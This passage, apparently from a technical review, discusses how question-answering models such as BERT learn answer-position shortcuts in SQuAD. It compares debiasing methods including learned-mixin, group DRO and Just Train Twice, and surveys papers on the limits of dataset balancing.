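These changes do not measure how much each treatment reduced reliance on the shortcut. Only repeating examples narrowed the gap between easy and hard examples for every shortcut. Learned-mixin narrowed it most on average, but often reduced accuracy on SQuAD itself. Confidence regularisation improved most of the scores on other datasets, but when it targeted word distance, the model's reliance on word distance rose by 1.1 points.

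Mikula and colleagues suggest that question-answering datasets share many shortcuts, so a model can do better on a new dataset by relying more on those shortcuts. They found that models trained on the other datasets relied on the same shortcuts as models trained on SQuAD. The exception was AdversarialQA, whose annotators wrote questions to defeat a SQuAD model. Training on it reduced reliance on every shortcut that exceeded the natural difference in difficulty.

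Nearly all of learned-mixin's drop in performance was on NaturalQuestions, where F1 fell by 13.9 points on average. With Ko and colleagues' answer prior as the bias model, the same method slightly raised the NaturalQuestions score of a model trained on that dataset. The experiments also differ in other ways, but Mikula and colleagues themselves blame their inconsistent results on their bias model, which was often almost certain of its answer. When the bias model is overconfident, the main model gains nothing from answering easy examples correctly. They therefore had to scale down the bias model's probabilities, and the best scale varied by shortcut. They chose the settings for both methods using the word-distance shortcut, and both methods performed best on that shortcut.

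Training time also differed. Ordinary training and repetition converged within 10,000 steps, confidence regularisation took 20,000 to 30,000, and learned-mixin took 60,000 to 100,000, although elsewhere the paper gives learned-mixin's slowdown as only 3.5 times. Ko and colleagues report about the same training time with and without their prior. All of Mikula and colleagues' figures come from single runs, so the small changes for repetition may be noise, but the large losses for learned-mixin are less likely to be.

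### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Repeating and weighting fix in advance how much each group counts. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training, so that the group with the highest loss counts most. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{K} q_g \, \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} L_i(\theta)$$

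where the weights $q_g$ are positive and add up to one. In the usual implementation, each step multiplies a group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell_g}$, with $\ell_g$ the group's current average loss, and rescales all the weights.

Suppose first-sentence answers have a loss of 0.4 and later answers have a loss of 3.2, with equal starting weights and $\eta = 0.1$. After one step, the weights are 0.43 for first-sentence answers and 0.57 for later answers. After ten steps with the same losses, they would be 0.06 and 0.94. As the loss on later answers falls, weight stops shifting to them.

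Group DRO would have two limits if applied to answer positions. The extreme set has no later answers whose loss could be measured, so the method fails there for the same reason as ordinary weighting. On natural SQuAD, BERT does equally well on early and late answers. If the training losses are also about equal, the weights stay equal and group DRO becomes the simple balanced weighting described earlier. It could make a difference on a set with a few late answers that the model learns poorly. A limited search found no study that tests it on answer positions.

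The evidence comes from tasks other than question answering. Idrissi and colleagues compared group DRO with simple balancing on two image datasets, *CelebA* (the celebrity portraits) and *Waterbirds*, and two text datasets. *CivilComments* contains online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not, and *MultiNLI* contains pairs of sentences in which negation words often indicate a contradiction. The team tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and dataset, with five runs each. The figures are accuracy on the worst group.

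| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Balanced sampling of groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding to equal groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the best average, but only because of MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, it averages 81.3, the same as balanced sampling and slightly below the 82.2 for discarding. Discarding also took about 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 minutes for group DRO.

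The MultiNLI result is relevant to SQuAD because the shortcut is mild in both datasets. Negation words appear in only 7% of MultiNLI pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too harsh for a mild shortcut, while group DRO can respond more flexibly. The group sizes support this, since the smallest of the six has 1,521 examples and cutting the others to match leaves 9,126 of 206,175, or 4%. Balancing SQuAD's five sentence groups the same way would keep 59%, so the same failure is much less likely there.

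Results also depend on training settings. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak regularisation and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for balanced sampling and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for discarding. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* proposes a mixture method for unequal classes that discards part of the larger class and evens out the rest by sampling, which limits how often the rarest examples recur. The mixture did better than discarding, repeating or weighting alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but worse than discarding on CelebA.

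More recent work gives no reason to prefer the elaborate methods by default. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* cites a 2024 study of pretrained models in which fine-tuning on a small balanced dataset produced significantly more robust models than fine-tuning on a large imbalanced one. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested both group DRO and resampling on the same data divided into groups in different ways, again outside question answering. Some divisions improved worst-group accuracy, while others lowered it below that of ordinary training and widened the gap between the best and worst groups. How the position groups are defined may therefore matter as much as which of the two methods is used.

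### Debiasing without a named bias

All the methods so far need someone to identify the shortcut, but Just Train Twice, which is in the table, does not. It trains a first model briefly, on the assumption that this model will learn the easiest shortcut, and collects the examples the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on data in which those examples are repeated, from 4 to 100 times in the trials of Idrissi and colleagues.

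If most answers were in the first sentence, the early mistakes should include many questions with later answers, and repeating those examples would roughly balance the positions. The method would do nothing for a set in which all the answers are in the first sentence, because a model using the shortcut would make no mistakes. In the comparison above, the method clearly improved on ordinary training only for CivilComments.

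*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) identifies minority examples by how a fully trained model reacts to small changes in the input. Retraining with more weight on those examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% and lowered accuracy in the larger groups by one to two points. The method flagged about twice as many examples as it should have, with little apparent harm. The result comes from one run on one image dataset, without a matched comparison with other methods. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% on the same dataset with ordinary training, after choosing the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy. Much of a gain like this can therefore depend on how well the baseline was tuned.

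That kind of tuning requires group labels for the development data, even if the training method does not. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for discarding, 14.9 for group DRO and 19.7 for Just Train Twice. Group labels can be expensive or sensitive for backgrounds in photographs or identities in comments, but answer position needs no extra labelling because every extractive example already records where the answer is. Methods that infer hidden groups therefore have little to offer against a known positional shortcut, though they might still help with one that nobody has measured.

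## Positional patterns that balanced data still leave unseen

Most of the balancing described so far equalises answer positions counted from the start of the passage. A model can also learn how far answers usually are from the words that a question shares with its passage. A training set with equal numbers of answers at each sentence position can still contain that pattern and others that nobody has measured.

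### Distance from the question's words

In *Look to the Right*, Shinoda and colleagues number the words of a passage from 0 and let the answer run from word $s$ to word $e$. If word $j$ also occurs in the question, its distance from the answer is

$$f(j) = \begin{cases} j - s & \text{if } j < s \\ 0 & \text{if } s \leq j \leq e \\ j - e & \text{if } j > e \end{cases}$$

The relative position $d$ is the distance with the smallest absolute value. It is negative when the nearest shared word comes before the answer and positive when it comes after.

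One SQuAD question is "How often is Notre Dame's the Juggler published?" The passage contains "The other magazine, The Juggler, is released twice a year", and the answer is "twice", which is word 7 of the sentence, counting from zero.

| Shared word | Place in the sentence | Distance from "twice" |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | −7 |
| The | 3 | −4 |
| Juggler | 4 | −3 |
| is | 5 | −2 |

So $d$ is −2 because of the word "is". Shinoda and colleagues deliberately count such function words because they are useful clues in reading. In their other example, the answer is the year 1924, and $d$ is −1 because "in" comes right before it. "Doctorate", which carries much more of the question's meaning, comes ten words later.

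When the nearest shared words are equally far away on both sides, $d$ has no single value, so the researchers left out such examples. Judging by their group sizes, 7,886 of SQuAD's 87,599 training answers (9%) have no usable value of $d$.

Equalising absolute positions may not change these distances at all. If $K$ sentence groups get equal weight, the share of answers at relative position $d$ becomes

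$$P_{\text{balanced}}(d) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{g=1}^{K} P(d \mid g)$$

This is the original distribution whenever distances are spread the same way in every group.

Shuffling sentences changes little more, because the other words in the answer's sentence move with it. "Marta Hale" comes right before "repaired" in all six orders of the lighthouse passage. A new neighbouring sentence can reduce $|d|$ only if it brings a shared word closer to the answer than the nearest one already there. That can't happen for about 64% of the SQuAD answers with a defined $d$, because they contain a shared word or have one right beside them in the same sentence.

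### Training on one range of distances

To test whether models use this pattern, Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT on four subsets of SQuAD, each restricted to certain relative positions. The table gives F1 on the development questions, grouped by $d$.

| Training set | Examples | ≤ −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SQuAD | 87,599 | 82.19 | 90.82 | 90.25 | 86.47 | 92.49 | 90.14 | 81.43 |
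| $d \leq -1$ | 33,256 | 78.17 | 88.34 | 88.38 | 67.82 | 71.62 | 77.22 | 69.54 |
| $\lvert d \rvert = 1$ | 30,003 | 65.62 | 77.69 | 88.70 | 69.96 | 90.88 | 80.84 | 66.42 |
| $d = 0$ | 21,266 | 60.75 | 67.94 | 73.11 | 82.85 | 67.72 | 64.74 | 52.88 |
| $d \geq 1$ | 25,191 | 68.03 | 74.63 | 74.08 | 63.21 | 90.28 | 89.44 | 75.42 |

When BERT was trained only on answers that contain a word from the question, it scored 82.85 on such answers but 52.88 on answers at least three words before the nearest such word. When trained on all the data, it scored 81.43 on the second group.

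The subsets contain only 24% to 38% of the full training set, and they were not compared with random samples of the same size. The scores at familiar distances give a rough idea of the effect of the smaller size. They were 0.7 to 6.0 points lower than with the full set, while scores at unseen distances were 9.3 to 28.6 points lower. Size therefore explains only a small part of the larger losses.

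Answer length may explain some of the rest for the $d = 0$ set. Longer answers are more likely to contain a shared word, so this set presumably has longer answers than the others. A model trained on it may therefore return spans that are too long.

The failure is much milder than the one for absolute position, where BERT trained on first-sentence answers scored 12.12 on answers in later sentences. One possible reason is that a passage has only one first sentence but usually shares many words with the question. A rule such as "choose something next to a shared word" therefore leaves many candidates, and the model still has to use the passage's content to choose among them.

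Even with all the data, answers three or more words from a shared word score about eight points lower than answers one or two words away. Shinoda and colleagues link this to how rare such distances are in training. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because BERT also scores lower at $d = 0$ than at −2 or +2, and at least one of those two distances must be rarer in training than 0. There are 21,266 training answers at $d = 0$ and 28,444 at all distances of two or more, both sides combined.

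Mikula and colleagues used agreement between human annotators to measure difficulty, and found that only answer length made a considerable difference. This makes it more likely that models learn to prefer nearby answers, and less likely that distant answers are just harder to find. However, agreement between people is only a rough measure of what is hard for BERT.

### A bias model that receives only the overlaps

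Shinoda and colleagues tried to repair the failures with the bias product and learned-mixin. Their main bias model is a second BERT that receives a 1 for each passage word that also occurs in the question and a 0 for every other word. The first ten words of the Juggler sentence become

$$1 \;\; 0 \;\; 0 \;\; 1 \;\; 1 \;\; 1 \;\; 0 \;\; 0 \;\; 0 \;\; 0$$

and the model has to guess from such strings where the answer starts and ends. It can't read, so it can only learn how answers are placed relative to the ones. Nobody has to describe that pattern in advance, as Ko and colleagues had to do with their table of answer positions.

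The next table shows how F1 changed when learned-mixin used this position-only model.

| Training set | ≤ −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d \leq -1$ | −1.17 | −1.62 | −2.13 | +6.44 | +11.04 | +5.59 | +6.40 |
| $\lvert d \rvert = 1$ | +8.14 | +2.94 | −2.60 | +4.54 | −1.24 | +2.14 | +5.62 |
| $d = 0$ | +4.34 | +2.53 | −0.60 | −1.53 | +0.57 | +3.73 | +6.66 |
| $d \geq 1$ | +3.14 | +5.78 | +5.89 | +8.12 | −2.75 | −5.11 | −1.18 |

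Scores rose in 18 of the 19 cells for unseen distances and fell in all nine for distances seen in training. The gains recovered only part of the loss. For the model trained on $d = 0$, F1 at $d \geq 3$ rose from 52.88 to 59.54, recovering 23% of the loss. The best result, at $d \geq 3$ after training on negative distances, recovered 54%. Learned-mixin had recovered 86% of the loss on SQuAD when the shortcut was the first sentence.

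The researchers also tried a simple rule as the bias model, and concluded that the position-only model improved scores for unseen distances more. This comparison is doubtful for two of the four training sets, because the rule's published formula seems to be reversed. When $d \leq -1$, the shared word comes before the answer, but the formula favours words that have a shared word after them. For $d \geq 1$, it makes the opposite mistake.

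If the code had the same error, the main model would have had to lower the scores of the words that the rule wrongly favoured. The results fit this. With the bias product, the model trained on negative distances fell from 71.62 to 25.23 at $d = 1$, and the model trained on positive distances fell from 74.08 to 29.08 at $d = -1$. For the $|d| = 1$ set, where direction makes no difference, learned-mixin did about as well with the rule as with the position-only model.

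On the full training set, learned-mixin with the position-only model left the gap at long distances unchanged, with scores of 82.48 and 81.21 at the two ends. It raised F1 from 67.11 to 80.44 on questions that share no word with their passage. The test has only 15 such questions, so the gain is equivalent to two of them going from entirely wrong to entirely right. Shinoda and colleagues call this result unreliable.

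### Balancing relative position directly

None of these experiments balances relative position. A limited search found one study that does, Mikula and colleagues' comparison of treatments. Their program splits SQuAD into two groups by the distance between the answer and the nearest word from the question, with the dividing line at seven words, and repeats examples from the smaller group.

In the development set, the weaker group has 1,651 of the 10,570 questions. If the training set has the same proportions, each example in that group appears about 5.4 times per pass. Repeating these examples reduced the model's reliance on word distance, but the loss on other datasets did not fall reliably during training. Fixing one shortcut this way also tended to slightly increase reliance on others.

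This balancing is coarse. It leaves the distances from zero to seven as skewed as before, and the measure ignores direction, so a set in which every answer followed a shared word could still count as balanced. Mikula and colleagues also did not test on distances missing from training.

SQuAD would allow finer groups with little loss of data. It has 21,266 answers at $d = 0$, 30,003 at a distance of one and 28,444 further away. Cutting each group to the size of the smallest would keep 63,798 answers, or 80% of those with a defined $d$.

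Another option is to reword the question, which changes the distance without changing the passage. Replacing "Who repaired the lamp?" with "Who fixed the lamp?" moves the relative position of "Marta Hale" from +1 to +2, because the nearest shared word is now "the". No study in the search tried either approach.

### Positions that no training answer occupied

Balancing gives equal weight to the positions that occur in the training data, but it can't add positions that never occur. For example, weighting the distances −1, −2 and −3 equally in the $d \leq -1$ set would still leave it with no answer whose nearest shared word comes after it.

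Training also lowers the scores of words at the missing positions, as it did for words in later sentences. Ko and colleagues could largely prevent this for absolute position by cutting the passages to their first sentence. No similarly simple cut works for relative position, because the words before and after a shared word are usually in the same sentence.

Models seem to handle an unseen position better when it is close to positions in the training data. After training on distances of exactly one, BERT scored 77.69 and 80.84 at a distance of two, but 65.62 and 66.42 at three or more. Similarly, a model that had come to perform evenly across positions in 20 documents became uneven again when given 30, more than it was trained on. Adding a few examples at intervals across the missing range might therefore help more than balancing the counts within a narrow range, though this remains to be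 tested.

### Equal totals can hide a perfect cue

Answer positions can also be equally common overall but still predictable from the question. Suppose a training set has 100 questions, half asking "who" and half asking "when".

| | Answer early | Answer late |
|---|---|---|
| "Who" questions | 50 | 0 |
| "When" questions | 0 | 50 |

Half the answers are early and half are late, so weighting by position would change nothing. Yet the first word of the question always gives the position away. Mutual information measures how much one feature $A$ reveals about another, $B$:

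$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The mutual information for this table is $2 \times 0.5 \times \log_2(0.5/0.25) = 1$ bit, the maximum possible for a choice between two positions. To remove the cue, each of the four cells needs 25 questions. Reweighting can't achieve this while two of the cells are empty, so someone has to write new questions or move the answers.

Balancing several features together means balancing every combination of their values. If feature $j$ has $k_j$ values, the number of groups is

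$$K = \prod_{j=1}^{m} k_j$$

Five sentence groups, five question types, three relative positions (before, inside and after) and two answer lengths give 150 combinations. SQuAD has enough examples to average 584 per combination, although the rarest would have far fewer. Seventeen yes-or-no features give 131,072 combinations, more than SQuAD has training examples, so many must be empty.

Balancing the features two at a time requires far fewer cells, because 17 features form 136 pairs with four cells each, or 544 in total. But this can leave a cue that depends on three features. For example, answers might be early for "who" questions about short passages and "when" questions about long ones, and late otherwise. Every pair of features could be perfectly balanced even though question type and passage length together determine the answer's position.

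### Can a dataset ever be fully balanced?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) turn this difficulty into a general argument about language data. They assume that in a task requiring real understanding, no single feature should reveal anything about the right label. The word "amazing" often appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in negative or sarcastic ones. They therefore call any link between one word and the label spurious.

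They then show how easily human habits create such links. Suppose early and late facts are equally common in a passage, but a question writer who comes across a late fact skips it with probability $r$ and looks for another. In their model, the share of early answers becomes

$$P(\text{early}) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

A writer who skips one in three of the facts late in a passage will produce questions with early answers 60% of the time. Collecting more questions from the same writer doesn't change that share.

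A larger dataset does make the skew easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues use the statistic

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share, $p_0$ the share expected without bias and $n$ the number of examples. For a 60% share against an expected 50%, $z$ is 2 with 100 examples and 20 with 10,000. In this sense, they argue, realistic datasets move further from the ideal as they grow.

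SQuAD shows that a detectable skew need not do much harm. If the five sentence groups are expected to contain equal numbers of answers, its share of first-sentence answers gives a $z$ of about 91. Yet BERT trained on all of SQuAD did equally well on first-sentence and later answers. Gardner and colleagues have evidence that some weak links do affect models. They gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Words strongly linked to a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than weakly linked words did. They acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

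Their analysis also shows that, under strong independence assumptions, edited examples lose a single-word bias if the edits change the label half the time. The same arithmetic applies to answer positions. If 70% of answers are in the first half of the passage and an editor moves every answer to the other half, 70% are then in the second half. Moving a randomly chosen 50% of the answers instead leaves equal numbers in each half.

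In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that balancing single words is not enough. They give a toy set of four reviews, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four pairs without learning what "not" does, and it would then get "not very good" wrong.

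Schwartz and Stanovsky show that extending balancing to pairs of words, and then to longer combinations, eventually leaves nothing to learn. For example, if a label is 1 when exactly one of two features is present, all the information about the label is in the pair, so balancing the pair removes it. In question answering, the extreme case would be the same question and passage appearing with every possible answer marked as correct.

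They leave open whether some intermediate point removes all spurious cues but keeps enough signal. They also doubt that reaching it would be desirable, because a reader who lacks context needs sensible defaults, such as assuming that people are happy to receive gifts. This objection has some force for answer position when the texts do put the important facts first, as the retrieval results on FEVER showed.

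Schwartz and Stanovsky say that balancing can still remove some spurious cues and improve generalisation, but they argue against expecting it to remove all of them.

### A test with thousands of cues

In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tried to balance thousands of cues at once in sentence pairs from SNLI, question–sentence pairs from QNLI and possible duplicate questions from QQP. For each dataset, they looked for a way to weight the examples that would make every common word equally frequent with every label. The table shows the average deviation from balance for the single words they targeted and for a random sample of 200 two-word phrases.

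| Dataset | Words targeted | Single words: before / after | Two-word phrases: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 / 0.040 | 0.059 / 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 / 0.012 | 0.134 / 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 / 0.047 | 0.215 / 0.224 |

The weights improved the balance of single words but worsened that of two-word phrases in all three datasets, which is consistent with Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument. On a fourth dataset, MNLI, even the single words became less balanced, perhaps because they had so little bias to begin with.

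Serrano and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on the weighted data and checked whether it did better when a word appeared with its usual label. The evidence of bias weakened but remained very strong for SNLI and QQP. For QNLI, it was mixed before weighting and disappeared afterwards.

One proposed explanation is that reweighting examples doesn't make the data more varied. The word "nobody" appears in 2,368 SNLI examples labelled as contradictions and only 13 with other labels. To give the three labels equal weight, each of those 13 examples would have to count about 364 times as much as a contradiction. A model can memorise 13 examples without learning anything general about "nobody", and it could likewise memorise a few heavily weighted answers at a rare position.

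The experiment is a limited test of complete balancing because the weights removed only 30% of the average deviation on SNLI, leaving the data far from balanced. The paper also reports the strength of the evidence for bias (p-values) but not the size of the accuracy gap, and with a large test set even a small gap gives strong evidence. Still, the results are a good reason to measure a model's behaviour after balancing instead of relying on the counts.

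Balancing sentence position involves only five groups, so it is a far smaller problem than balancing thousands of overlapping words. It worked well in the shuffling experiments, where BERT recovered 93% of its lost F1. The general arguments apply more strongly to attempts to remove every positional cue at once.

### Which cues are worth removing

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, another reply to Gardner and colleagues, Eisenstein (2022) questions whether every link between a feature and a label is a problem. Eisenstein distinguishes a feature being uninformative, which means that knowing it doesn't help to predict the label, from the label being invariant to the feature, which means that changing the feature doesn't change the label.

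Suppose 70% of reviews that mention pizza are positive because the reviewers like pizza. The word "pizza" then helps predict whether a review is positive, even though replacing it with "sushi" would not change the label. This link is worth removing because it is likely to break with a different group of reviewers. The word "delicious" would predict positive reviews even if the reviewers had no preference between foods, and replacing it with "greasy" can change the label.

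A feature can also matter without being informative on its own. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain "not", the word doesn't predict the label, yet adding it to a review can reverse the review's meaning. Equal counts therefore don't show which cues are harmful, and Eisenstein concludes that identifying them requires knowledge of the task.

Absolute answer position is a fairly clear case. Moving the sentence about Marta Hale changes the position numbers in the training label, but the correct answer to "Who repaired the lamp?" is still "Marta Hale", as long as the move doesn't damage the text. Schwartz and Stanovsky's worry about destroying the task is less serious here because spreading answers over the passage preserves the connection between question and content.

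Relative position is less clearly irrelevant to the answer. "Marta Hale" is beside "repaired" because English usually puts the subject next to its verb, and a reader is right to use that pattern. But if the passage had "broke" in place of "repaired", she would no longer be the answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features of this kind, which the label partly depends on, are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones. This may also be why, in the mixture experiments of Shinoda and colleagues, the word-matching gap persisted while the sentence-position gap closed.

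Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, study data balancing in general and find that in many cases it does not remove only the unwanted dependencies. It can also interfere with other remedies such as regularisation. They recommend working out what causes what in a task before balancing its data.

For relative position, that would mean separating closeness due to grammar from closeness due to how annotators phrase their questions. The position-only model doesn't separate them, because its input is 1 for both "is" and "repaired". This may be partly why training with it lowered BERT's scores by 1 to 5 points at every familiar distance.
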